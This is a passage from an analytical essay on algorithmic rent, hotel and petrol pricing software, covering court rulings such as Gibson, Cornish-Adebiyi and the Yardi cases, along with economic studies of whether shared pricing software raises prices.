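Other critics blame the housing shortage for high rents. Mason (2026) argues this in *Algorithmic Rental Pricing is an Affordable Housing Solution*, as did the International Center for Law & Economics (2025) when it opposed a ban in Portland. The Council itself called the shortage the root cause of high housing costs. A citywide shortage can't explain why users' rents rise with the number of other users nearby, since Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings in the same city and year. But the critics are right about the scale of the effect, because removing a 1.4% markup would not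 make an expensive city affordable.

The most developed economic objection is in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, by Doane, Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and a colleague. Froeb and Tschantz have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. All four accept an increase of about 1.5% as the best published estimate and contrast it with the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. They attribute the difference to high occupancy, which averaged 94.3% in US apartments in February 2026. A full building can't take tenants who leave a rival, so it puts little competitive pressure on the rival, which would gain little by coordinating with it.

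This is a plausible reason for a small effect, and it doesn't contradict Calder-Wang and Kim's finding. The other two arguments fit the data less well. One is that better forecasts make landlords less inclined to hold apartments empty in the hope of a richer tenant, which should lower rents and raise occupancy. The other is that landlords who know when rivals have empty apartments will compete harder for tenants. In Calder-Wang and Kim's data, users had higher rents and lower occupancy than non-users for most of the 2010s, and YieldStar buildings had lower occupancy where more of their neighbours pooled data through the same program. Better forecasts may still have pushed rents down and occupancy up, but if so, something else outweighed them.

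Abbott (2025), in *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements*, warns that lawsuits may discourage firms from using efficient software. The 2009 results give this concern some support, since tenants in buildings that used the software paid less during the recession than they otherwise would have.

### Rents after the bans

Recent bans on some uses of rent-setting software should eventually provide better evidence of its effect on rents. Philadelphia's ban took effect in February 2025, Berkeley's in January 2026 and Minneapolis's in March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic rent pricing litigation expands under new state and local laws* (2026). New York State's took effect on 15 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025).

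*The tech ban driving up housing prices*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from June 2026, pointed out that asking rents had risen 7.3% in a year in New York City and 16.9% in San Francisco, which both have bans. These figures are weak evidence about the bans' effects, because about half of New York's year came before the state's ban and there is no comparison with similar cities that allow the software. Rents also change for many other reasons. National rents in October 2026 were higher than both a month and a year earlier, as Strupp (2026) reported in *October apartment rents rose MOM for first time since 2022*.

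There appears to be no controlled study yet of rents after a ban or after the RealPage settlement. The settlement could make a better experiment than the merger did, because it requires RealPage to change how the software works.

### One vendor and higher rents

This evidence fits fairly well with Ezrachi and Stucke's forecast that a shared vendor would raise prices. Rents were higher where more rivals used the same program, though this result is less secure for YieldStar than for LRO. The test for joint profits also supports the forecast. Apartments were also a less likely market for coordination than the petrol stations Ezrachi and Stucke had in mind. However, the estimated increase is small, and during the recession the software lowered rents on balance.

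Their forecast that pooled data would strengthen the effect has less support. LRO did not pool its clients' private data as YieldStar did, yet the neighbourhood effect was at least as large for LRO, and the test favoured joint profit maximisation for both programs. If that result is right, the RealPage settlement's limits on private data may leave much of the markup in place. The tests could also be detecting something other than the software, such as contact between landlords in the same user group.

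## Casino hotels and Yardi: court rulings on shared pricing software

Judges in other cases had to decide how much the use of competitors' private data matters in law, whatever its effect on rents. They also had to decide whether competitors agree on anything with each other by signing up with the same vendor, a question the US agencies had only partly answered in 2017.

Most of these rulings came early in a lawsuit, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they plausibly amount to a violation. A judge ruled on evidence of how the software worked in only one of the cases below.

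### A message to travel agents

Eturas, a Lithuanian company, ran an online booking system that travel agencies used on their own websites. In August 2009 it messaged the agencies through the system to announce a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply it. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

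In January 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Eturas* that sending the message did not prove that an agency had read it. But if an agency knew about the message, the authority could presume that it had joined a concerted practice, a form of collusion looser than an agreement that European law also forbids. The agency could rebut this presumption by objecting openly, reporting the cap to the authorities or showing that it had regularly given discounts above the cap.

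An agency that knew about the cap and did not object could therefore be held liable, even if it had never contacted a competitor. This was an easier case than the American ones, because Eturas told all the agencies about a specific limit that would apply to them all. A hotel that buys pricing software gets recommendations for its own rooms, and nobody announces a common price.

### Las Vegas

Casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City used pricing software from the same vendor, Rainmaker, which the hotel technology company Cendyn bought in 2019. Rainmaker's main program, GuestRev, continuously collected a hotel's own prices and bookings and recommended room rates at least once a day. A companion program collected rivals' public prices. Hotels could let GuestRev set rates automatically, and staff needed special permission to override it. Cendyn advertised that clients accepted 90% of its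 recommendations.

Hotel guests sued in both cities. In Las Vegas they first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. A federal judge in Nevada dismissed that claim in October 2023. As Ohlhausen and her co-authors reported in 2024, the judge called it a "fatal deficiency" that the guests had not shown the hotels had to accept the recommendations. The guests amended their complaint and lost again. On appeal they dropped the claim of an agreement among the hotels and argued only that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices.

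The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). The judges reasoned that a licence obliges Cendyn to supply software and the hotel to pay for it, but does not limit what the hotel may charge or stop it from buying other software. They compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. All the hotels might then charge for a later check-out, but each would still want to win guests from the others.

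The judges added that even if every hotel had known that its rivals used Cendyn, choosing it too would have been lawful as long as the hotels had no agreement with each other. In 2018 a company could not tell from the US agencies' statements whether it could legally sign up with its competitors' vendor in the hope that prices would rise. In the western states this is now legal, at least if the vendor does not share confidential data and the clients have not agreed to follow its advice.

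The comparison with market research is not very convincing. Knowing when guests like to check out should not make a hotel manager less afraid of being undercut. But in Calder-Wang and Kim's rental data, rents were higher where more nearby buildings used the same program, which is hard to explain if the program only supplies information about customers.

The Ninth Circuit said its analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others, which the guests had not alleged. It did not decide whether a firm that gives a vendor binding control of its prices restrains trade. The full court declined to reconsider the case in December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*, and the Supreme Court refused to hear it in April 2026.

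### Atlantic City

The Atlantic City guests went further in their suit against six casino hotels and Cendyn. They claimed that the software combined private, real-time data from all the hotels, and that each hotel knew this and knew the others knew it. They also claimed that hotels were supposed to override a price only in "need and extreme circumstances", and that Cendyn scored them on how often they did so. A former Cendyn vice president had publicly advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

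The guests also pointed to prices. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, while inflation over the same period was about 14%.

A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the casino hotel case in September 2024, concluding that the guests had not properly alleged an agreement among the hotels. The hotels had signed up for Cendyn's pricing software over 14 years, which did not look like joint action to the judge, and they could still set their own prices. The judge also thought the guests had not properly alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data.

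On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). The judges thought the sign-up dates mattered little, because the guests were complaining that the hotels all kept using the software and following its prices afterwards. They found the claims about pooled data specific enough, since the guests could not be expected to explain a secret program before seeing evidence about it.

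The judges also relied on the economics of casinos. A casino hotel has an extra reason to fill its rooms, because guests gamble, so it should cut its prices when occupancy is falling unless it is confident that its rivals will not cut theirs. The Third Circuit wrote that "we can think of no other explanation" for the hotels' behaviour than collusion.

Another possible explanation is that better forecasts showed hotels that the guests they attracted with cheap rooms did not gamble enough to be worth the discount. The Las Vegas guests had described the same change in strategy, from filling rooms to charging more, and the Ninth Circuit saw only firms trying to maximise profit. Official figures that the Third Circuit cited are consistent with the forecasting explanation. Rooms brought in about 11% of the industry's revenue in the 2017 report and 19% in the 2019 report, while the casinos' share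 fell from 72% to 55%. Higher room prices would account for part of that shift, whatever caused them.

Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, suggested that the ruling might lead to Supreme Court review. But the conflict between the two appeals courts is narrower than it looks. The guests in the Las Vegas case had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with each other, so the Ninth Circuit never decided that question.

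The software presumably handled data in much the same way in both cities, but only the Atlantic City guests alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' private data, and they still have to prove it. The different results may therefore come more from how the lawyers wrote their complaints than from what the software did.

### Yardi in Washington State

Yardi, a Californian company, sells property management software to landlords. Its rent-setting program, formerly RENTmaximizer, is now called Revenue IQ. In a class action in Seattle, renters alleged that from 2011 landlords gave Yardi confidential rents and other data, knowing that Yardi would use the data to recommend rents to competing landlords.

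On 4 December 2024, Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington let *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc.* go ahead. The landlords had not met as a group, but he did not think they needed to. He relied on a 1939 Supreme Court case about film distributors, who had each accepted a proposal knowing that the others had received it and that it would work only if they cooperated. In his view, Yardi's advertising was an invitation, which landlords accepted by signing up.

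He also thought a landlord would share sensitive data only if it expected its competitors to do the same. This argument is weaker, because a landlord that only wanted better forecasts would accept the same exchange. Sharing data shows that a landlord expected to benefit from its rivals' data, but not that it expected them to keep rents high.

Lasnik then applied the per se rule, disagreeing with the Tennessee judge in the RealPage case, who had chosen the rule of reason. Gaps in the evidence of a conspiracy, such as uncertainty about when each landlord joined, and the novelty of pricing software had influenced the Tennessee judge. Lasnik answered that doubts about whether competitors fixed prices do not justify judging price fixing by a more lenient standard. He also thought the method didn't matter, because the Supreme Court had held in 1940 that the "machinery" of price fixing is immaterial.

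Lasnik's reasoning seems sound, but it makes the case depend almost entirely on proving an agreement. He acknowledged that the landlords might still show that they had given Yardi no private data or had often ignored its recommendations.

One landlord, FPI Management, agreed to settle for $2.8 million in September 2025. Yardi asked for an early ruling in its favor, arguing that its source code showed that the software did not use competitors' confidential data. In March 2026 the renters were opposing that request and seeking more evidence of how Yardi's staff had allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents, according to Law360's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*. Later that month Lasnik dismissed ten out-of-state property managers because his court had no jurisdiction over them, the trade news site Multifamily Dive reported. Yardi and the landlords with ties to Washington stayed in the case.

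### Yardi in California

Renters in California brought a similar case under state law, and Judge Michael Markman initially let it proceed on similar grounds. Both sides then agreed to look first at whether the program used one client's data to price another client's flats, and Yardi handed over its source code.

On 6 October 2025, Markman found in the Alameda County Superior Court's *Mach v. Yardi Systems, Inc* (2025) that landlords entered their own rents into Revenue IQ, but the software could not use them to recommend a price to anyone else. A user typically picked three to five comparable buildings for each type of flat. Yardi got some of the rents for these buildings by having staff phone landlords and pretend to be looking for a flat. Markman called this the "exact opposite" of the scheme that the renters had alleged, in which landlords gave up their data in return for their competitors'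 data.

The closest thing to pooling was an optional setting that predicted how many of a building's flats would be available in 30 days. It adjusted the building's own data using nationwide trends, which were partly based on prices. Markman did not treat this as sharing competitors' rents. RealPage's settlement similarly allows some use of old data to estimate statewide effects.

The renters then changed their argument, saying it did not matter what data the program used because the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt a common program and beat the market. Markman rejected this. He found no evidence that the landlords had agreed with each other to use Revenue IQ, and he cited *Gibson* for the point that buying the same software is not a violation. He also thought the new theory would probably fall under the rule of reason, which would require the renters to show market power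 across California.

Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025) describes this as the first ruling on algorithmic price fixing at the summary judgment stage, when a judge looks at the evidence before any trial. The ruling does not bind the federal court in Seattle, but both cases concern the same program. Lasnik assumed that Yardi used landlords' private data to advise their competitors, but Markman found that it could not.

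### Is fixing a starting price enough?

In all the American cases, the defendants stressed that they could reject the software's recommendations. The Justice Department and the FTC argued that this was no defence in statements of interest, which are briefs the government files in cases to which it is not a party. The department filed one in the RealPage litigation in November 2023, and the two agencies filed one in the Yardi case in March 2024 and another in the Atlantic City case.

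The agencies argued that competitors "may not agree to fix the starting point of pricing", even if customers end up paying something different (quoted in MLex's *Rent-fixing claims against Yardi, landlords not doomed by pricing discretion*, 2024). Suppose two landlords would each have advertised a flat at $1,900 but agree to advertise at $2,000. If tenants usually bargain 3% off, they now pay $1,940 rather than $1,843. The landlords have not agreed on a final rent, but their agreement costs each tenant $97 a month.

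An appeals court set a precedent in 1960 when it upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association that had circulated a price list for its members to use as a starting point, even though no dealer had to follow it.

The agencies' second argument was that an invitation to act together, followed by conduct that shows acceptance, can create such an agreement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2024). On this view, rival landlords commit a per se violation if they "jointly delegate key aspects of their pricing" to the same program, in the words of the agencies' brief (quoted in The Real Deal's *DOJ, FTC oppose dismissal motion in Yardi lawsuit*, 2024). This went further than their 2017 note, which had barely covered firms that knowingly used the same vendor but made no promises to each other.

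The Atlantic City hotels told the appeals court that there was no problem with businesses separately choosing the same service, according to Law360's *Karen Cornish-Adebiyi, et al v. Caesars Entertainment Inc, et al*. Ohlhausen and colleagues, whose firm represents a defendant in the RealPage litigation, compared the software to a manufacturer's suggested retail price. Courts have generally found no agreement when a manufacturer suggests prices to its dealers, or even presses them to comply, unless it coerces them.

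The two sides were partly arguing about different situations. The car dealers had agreed on the list among themselves, whereas dealers who each follow a manufacturer's suggestion have not. Neither comparison shows whether competitors who knowingly sign up with the same vendor are more like the first group or the second.

The agencies did make progress on the narrower point. The Ninth Circuit accepted that hotels could be liable for agreeing to follow optional recommendations. The Third Circuit held that competitors who agree on prices are fixing them, even if they don't always charge those prices, although it thought a case might fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations. But the Ninth Circuit found the car dealers' case different because those dealers had agreed with each other, and the Las Vegas guests no longer claimed that the hotels had done so.

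### How the rulings compare

| Case | Pooled private data | Recommendations | Users' knowledge of each other | Legal test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eturas* (EU, 2016) | Not an issue | 3% cap, avoidable with extra steps | All received the same message, if they read it | Concerted practice under EU law | Agencies that knew and did not object could be liable |
| *Gibson* (Las Vegas, 2025) | Not alleged | Optional, 90% accepted | Not enough without an agreement | Neither US test, because the court found no restraint of trade | Hotels won |
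| *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City, 2026) | Alleged | Optional, 90% accepted | Alleged in detail | Treated as price fixing between competitors, with no separate ruling on the test | Case revived |
| *Duffy* (Seattle, 2024) | Alleged | Optional, mostly followed | Alleged, through advertising and shared data | Per se | Case continues against Yardi and some landlords |
| *Mach* (California, 2025) | Disproved by the source code | Optional | No evidence of an agreement to use the program together | No agreement, so neither test decided the case | Yardi won |

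In the American cases, plaintiffs who alleged that the vendor pooled private data got past the first stage, and those who did not allege it, or could not support it, lost. Whether clients could reject the recommendations does not distinguish the winning cases from the losing ones. In both casino cases, the acceptance rate was 90% and staff needed permission to override the recommendations.

In 2024, Ohlhausen and colleagues wrote that users' discretion was arguably the greatest risk factor. That was a fair reading of the Nevada and Tennessee rulings at the time, but the later decisions have made discretion look less important than the data.

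### Did the Bob test decide the cases?

Ohlhausen's 2017 test predicted well what judges would care about. The Third Circuit quoted it in full at the end of its opinion and noted that the alleged hub was named Rainmaker, not Bob. Judge Lasnik quoted the same speech in the Yardi case. The test depends on Bob's use of confidential information, and the American cases divide along a similar line.

But the test did not decide these cases, partly because someone first has to find out what the software does. The two Yardi courts worked from opposite accounts of the same program, and only the source code could show which was right. With a human consultant, a lawyer could ask him under oath what he did.

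The test is also about Bob's conduct, while US law depends on what his clients agreed to. If Bob secretly pools his clients' data, he may be doing something Ohlhausen would condemn, but clients who know nothing about it have not conspired with each other. The Atlantic City judges therefore relied heavily on the claim that each hotel knew where the recommendations came from. Once a court accepts that there was an agreement, the Bob test does not help it choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason, and judges in Tennessee and Washington chose differently on very similar allegations.

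### Did the law leave a gap?

Ezrachi and Stucke expected competition law to apply to some hub-and-spoke arrangements but to be hard to apply to the predictable agent and the autonomous machine. These cases all involved a shared vendor, so they offer little evidence about programs that firms buy or develop separately. The forecast about shared vendors looks right so far. The law may apply to a vendor that pools private data, but as the western judges read it, a vendor that uses only public data can advise a whole market, with its clients' knowledge, without anyone breaking the law.

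In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi argues that the gap comes from how judges interpret "agreement" and that existing law could close it. Courts tolerate ordinary price matching because it is hard to prove collusive and no sensible court order would stop it. Sethi argues that neither reason applies to software, since experts can test a program and a judge can order a firm to stop using it. For a shared vendor, Sethi proposes testing whether its clients' average price rises as more firms sign up.

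Harrington made a similar point about remedies in 2018, though he thought the law needed a new rule. No court has yet adopted Sethi's theory, and the Supreme Court declined to hear *Gibson*, which would have given it a chance to consider the question.

Sethi's proposed test is close to Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison of neighbourhoods, which found an effect for both YieldStar and LRO, although LRO did not automatically pool private data. If that finding is right, the courts' dividing line would allow software that raised rents about as much as the software it puts at risk. LRO is an imperfect example because some of its users got competitors' rents by asking them directly, which could itself create legal problems.

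How much the gap matters also depends on what vendors do next. After the RealPage settlement and the Atlantic City ruling, vendors have a strong legal reason to stop pooling private data, and public prices are an obvious alternative. More of the market could therefore move to the kind of pricing software that *Gibson* did not restrict, except where legislatures have written stricter rules.

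## Petrol stations in Germany

If American rental software vendors stop pooling private data and rely on public prices, their software will work much as petrol pricing software already can in Germany. Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, part of the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority. The unit passes the prices on to apps, websites and car navigation systems, and rival stations' software can read them too.

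Ezrachi and Stucke also used petrol as their example in 2017 and named one vendor, a2i Systems. According to trade publications, pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany that year.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used German petrol prices to study, for the first time, how the spread of pricing software affected competition in a real market. Two of the four economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised the accepted version in an article of the same name.

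Vendors publish little about how their programs work. According to Clark and Ershov, the promotional material describes a program that trains on past prices, sales and costs, then sets prices and adjusts them based on the resulting sales. Vendors also say that most clients let the software run without human intervention. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted a2i's software. He thinks fuel suits outside vendors because stations often change prices several times a day, in cycles of sharp rises and slow falls, which leaves room to improve on their current pricing rules.

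### Finding the software in the prices

No public record lists which stations use pricing software, so Assad and colleagues inferred its use from changes in each station's pricing. They tracked the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to a competitor's change, and the responses to crude oil prices and local weather.

For each station and marker, the test checks every week as a possible break. It measures how much better the data fit two separate patterns, one before that week and one after, than a single pattern. The week with the largest improvement is the station's best candidate for a break.

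Every station has a most likely break date, even if nothing happened there, and a single marker can jump because of a new manager or competitor. Assad and colleagues therefore counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors' material suggests the software became widely available.

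The timing of the breaks is better evidence than the 20% share of stations that passed the test. If each break fell in a random week over three years, between a fifth and a quarter of stations would pass by chance. But random breaks would not cluster in one summer, so something probably did change at many stations in 2017. The test is less reliable for individual stations, because it probably counts some that never bought the software and misses some that did.

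Adopters may also differ from other stations. A capable manager, for example, might buy the software but would have raised margins without it. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a station adopts but should not affect its margins in any other way. They chose the brand headquarters' decision to adopt, because headquarters may subsidise new technology for its stations, as brands did with electronic payment. They could not observe that decision either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted.

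Suppose half of brand A's stations use the software and none of brand B's do. If margins rise 0.4 cents a litre more at brand A than at brand B, the software must have raised margins by about 0.8 cents a litre at each station that used it.

### What happened to margins

In the accepted version, adoption raised margins (the retail price minus the wholesale cost) by about 15% on average. As with a2i's own trial, higher margins alone are not proof that competition weakened, so Assad and colleagues compared stations with different numbers of competitors.

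A station with no competitor in its postal code has nobody to coordinate with, so any gain there must come from better pricing. Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins at these monopoly stations. In their January 2021 draft, the highest prices at such stations fell, which suggests the software helped some customers there.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the pricing software. If just one station in a two-station market had it, neither the average margin nor the average price changed. In the 2021 draft, two-station markets where both adopted had margins 3.2 cents a litre higher than markets where neither did. Prices rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

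If the software had only improved forecasting, it should have helped a station whether or not its rival also used it. The result is therefore good evidence that the software weakened competition.

There is less evidence for larger markets. In the 2021 draft, adopting stations with at least one competitor gained 0.9 cents a litre on average, but this figure combines small and large markets. The German study supports Ezrachi and Stucke's forecast for markets with two and three stations, but it has no separate result for the five or six sellers they mentioned.

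### Which figures to use

The estimates changed between versions. The journal abstract gives no percentages, and the authors' own summaries differ. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which announced a webinar by Ershov a few months after the paper's publication, gives a lower figure for small markets than his article with Clark.

| Version | Average rise in margins | Rise where all local stations adopted |
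|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues, July 2020 draft | 12% | Nearly 30% |
| Assad and colleagues, September 2020 draft | 9% | 28% |
| Assad and colleagues, January 2021 draft | 9% | 38% |
| Clark and Ershov, on the accepted version | About 15% | Almost 40% |
| MSI, July 2024 | Not given | 30% |

The first three rows of the last column cover two-station markets, and the last two rows cover markets with two or three stations. The method also changed. The 2021 draft used three markers, including the average size of price changes, and classed about 30% of stations as adopters.

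Two 2025 publications still quote the older numbers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report on AI safety, gives 9% and 28%. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a survey of the research, repeats the 28% while citing the 2024 journal article. A safer estimate is a rise of about 30% to 40% where every local station had adopted algorithmic pricing. All versions of the study found a rise, except at monopoly stations.

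### Why the rise took a year

Margins did not start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs. Assad and colleagues read this delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude tacitly. At about the time margins rose, stations in two-station markets became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a rival's increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. They interpret this to mean that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable, because the rival always cuts its price too.

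The delay counts against the idea that the software raised margins simply by being switched on, since a fixed rule to match every cut would have worked from the first day. But managers can learn as well as software. They might have noticed over several months that price cuts no longer won customers, and changed the program's settings.

The speed of the German increase is also hard to reconcile with the simulations. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) notes that the best-known simulated programs needed about a million rounds to learn to collude. German stations changed prices about once an hour, so a million rounds would take more than a century. Frick's more modern method needed about 50,000 rounds, or almost six years, and produced stable collusion in only about a third of cases.

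This makes it less likely that the German programs learned the way the simulated ones did, but it does not refute Assad and colleagues, because commercial programs start with past data and may use quite different methods. Frick points out that the German timescale, which he puts at a couple of years, is close to what researchers found among people setting petrol prices by hand.

### Other explanations

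The main weakness is that nobody outside the companies knows what software the stations were running. The result would be evidence about shared vendors if both stations in a town used a2i, but evidence for the predictable agent or the autonomous machine if they had bought different programs. Clark and Ershov say the data cannot distinguish these cases and recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software.

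Evidence from another industry suggests that the vendor may matter. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studied vendors that write bids for batteries selling power into electricity markets. Bids from the same vendor moved together more than bids from different vendors, and the gap widened after a July 2025 reform that changed what information was disclosed. However, similar bids do not prove higher prices, and batteries are a very different business from petrol stations.

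Errors in identifying adopters could also affect the size of the estimate. In the example of brands A and B, suppose the test finds only 40% of brand A's stations to be users when the true figure is 50%. Dividing the same 0.4 cents by 0.4 instead of 0.5 gives an effect of 1 cent instead of 0.8. Wrongly counting some of brand B's stations as users would exaggerate the effect in the same way. The 15% may therefore be too high. Such errors would less easily explain why margins rose only where every station had adopted.

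The brand instrument has a different problem. Suppose the headquarters of several brands decided in 2017 to end local price wars and told their stations to match price cuts quickly, using ordinary software. Those stations would change prices more often and respond faster, so they would look like adopters. Margins would rise only at stations with local rivals, and only once all of those rivals had also ended their price wars, so comparing monopoly stations with others would not rule this out.

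In that case the forecast about the predictable agent would still be right, but the study would provide little evidence about machine learning. Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015, so matching was not new to the market.

Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software company. Their price data are public, so others could repeat the study, but no independent team appears to have published a replication. In a 2026 article, the CMA listed the study as one of "a few real-world, empirical studies" that support concern about algorithmic collusion. The study's closest counterpart is Calder-Wang and Kim's work on rents.

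### What happened when governments published prices

The 2017 forecasters relied on studies of published petrol prices in Chile, Perth and Germany, but later research has made the German evidence look weaker.

In Chile, stations had to post their prices on a government website from February 2012. Ezrachi and Stucke reported the economist Fernando Luco's finding that margins rose by 10% on average. Margins rose most in low-income areas, where few drivers compared prices, and least in high-income areas, where many did. They fell in some areas where drivers compared prices a lot. Publishing prices helps sellers watch each other and helps customers shop around, so the effect depends partly on which group uses the information more.

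In Perth, stations had to submit the next day's prices by 2 p.m., and everyone could see them from 2.30 p.m. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that BP, the market leader, learned to use this system by trial and error. After 2010, BP began raising prices on Thursdays, at first at most of its own stations. Competitors joined in at different speeds, and within about two years Thursday had become the normal day for increases. Margins improved substantially. People ran the scheme with a published timetable and no learning software, so it is good evidence that six sellers can coordinate without an agreement.

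The German evidence is disputed. The price increase that Ezrachi and Stucke cited comes from a 2016 study by Ralf Dewenter, Ulrich Heimeshoff and Hendrik Lüth. Felix Montag and Christoph Winter's *Price Transparency Against Market Power* later found the opposite, estimating that publication cut margins by about 13%. Comparison with earlier prices is difficult because neither team had official station prices from before August 2013, when the unit did not yet exist.

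Montag and Winter's result is plausible because the big German companies were already watching each other closely. Publishing prices may have given drivers a lot of new information and the companies very little. If so, it weakens one of Ezrachi and Stucke's better replies to the sceptics, which is that publishing prices helped five companies coordinate without secret talks.

Assad and colleagues' result does not depend on this dispute, because the price data they used in 2021 ran from January 2016 to December 2018, when publication was already in force. Both findings could be right, since publishing prices may have helped customers at first, and software that used the same data may have helped stations more a few years later.

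### Raising prices only at noon

German stations were changing their prices 22 times a day on average, according to *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise*, a 2026 note by the Bundestag's research service. That year the government introduced a "12 o'clock rule", under which stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time.

Researchers at two economic research institutes, DICE in Düsseldorf and ZEW, found that petrol margins had risen by about six cents a litre on average since the rule took effect. That is nearly twice the effect that Assad and colleagues reported in their 2021 draft for two-station markets where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing. Margins rose most at small chains and independent stations, and least at large chains.

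The estimate is uncertain because the researchers studied only a short period, when the conflict with Iran was disrupting fuel prices. For that reason, they gave no figure for diesel. Petrol prices also reacted to the conflict, with a delay, so some of the six cents may be due to the conflict rather than the rule.

The noon rule delays only price increases, so it differs from the delay that Ezrachi and Stucke suggested as a remedy. A rival can still match a cut at once, and the station that cut first can't raise its price again until the next noon, so cutting is riskier than before. The rule also gives all stations the same time to raise prices, much as Thursday did in Perth. A rule that delayed responses to price cuts would be a fairer test of Ezrachi and Stucke's idea.

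### Investigations and lawsuits

As of early December 2026, no competition authority appears to have brought a case over petrol-pricing algorithms. Canada's Competition Bureau has come closest. In July 2024 it obtained a court order requiring Kalibrate, a company that advises petrol stations on prices, to hand over records (Competition Bureau 2024). The bureau wanted to know whether Kalibrate's pricing guidance, and the information it gives stations about their competitors, harmed competition. It said it had not concluded that there was any wrongdoing.

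The Bundeskartellamt announced the end of a long inquiry into the fuel industry in *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025). The inquiry also examined the effects of frequent price changes at stations. The authority's checks under the noon rule mainly concern stations that raised prices too late, according to osna.fm's *German Antitrust Authority Investigates Loopholes in New Gas Price Hike Rules*.

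Another recent change may matter more for algorithms. The law firm Steptoe's *Fuel prices and competition law* explains that if the Bundeskartellamt identifies a conspicuous gap between a fuel company's costs and its prices, the company must now justify it. The authority would not need to show that competitors had an agreement or find out what their software does.

In June 2026, American drivers filed a proposed class action in California over Kalibrate's software, as Rico (2026) reported in *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices*. The defendants include Marathon, BP, 7-Eleven and the supermarket company Albertsons, according to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*. The drivers claim that stations gave Kalibrate confidential cost and sales data and control of their prices, and that the software warned stations of a "downward spiral"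 to discourage them from undercutting competitors.

A second lawsuit followed in December against chains including Wawa, a convenience store company (Hurley, 2026, *Wawa among gas station chains accused of using AI*). No court has yet ruled on the claims in either case.

Judging by the hotel and rental cases, the California drivers have a better chance of getting past the first stage because of their claim about confidential data. A German driver with the same complaint might not be able to make that claim, because a pricing program there can get rivals' prices from the government's feed.

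## Online retailers and Amazon's marketplace

Online shops publish their prices on web pages, so rivals' software can read them without a government feed. Many sellers use simple pricing rules, such as "charge a cent less than the cheapest rival". The poster sellers used rules like this to carry out an agreement, but sellers can also use them without one. Online retail is therefore a good test of the predictable agent, the scenario in which firms stop undercutting each other because they can foresee how rivals' software will react.

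### Five shops with different clocks

For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019), Brown and MacKay recorded hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. A packet of Claritin is the same at every retailer, so quality can't explain differences in price.

Brown and MacKay call the retailers A to E without saying which is which. Only A has no physical shops selling these medicines, so it is presumably Amazon. A and B could change a price within the hour. C changed prices early each morning, and D and E did so just after midnight on Sundays. On an average day, A changed the price of 37% of its products and D changed 2%.

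The two fastest shops, A and B, also reacted to the slow ones. Brown and MacKay compared weeks in which D changed the price of a product on a Sunday with weeks in which it could have but didn't. Over the three days after a change, A changed its price for that product 13% more often, and B 34% more often.

Shops that could change their prices faster charged less. For the same product, B charged about 7% more than A, C about 10% more, D 28% more and E 33% more. Delivery costs do not seem to be the reason. Brown and MacKay compared packs that differed only in the number of tablets to separate a fixed charge per pack from the price per tablet. The fixed charges were not consistently higher at the expensive shops. But the comparison covers only five shops, and customers of the slower ones may compare prices less.

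### Undercutting by a cent

A seller who always undercuts looks like a fierce competitor. A small example shows how such a seller can keep prices high.

Two sellers offer the same phone charger, which costs each of them $10. Each day, 100 people buy one, and nobody will pay more than $20. Each seller has 20 regular customers who never compare prices, and the other 60 buy from the cheaper seller.

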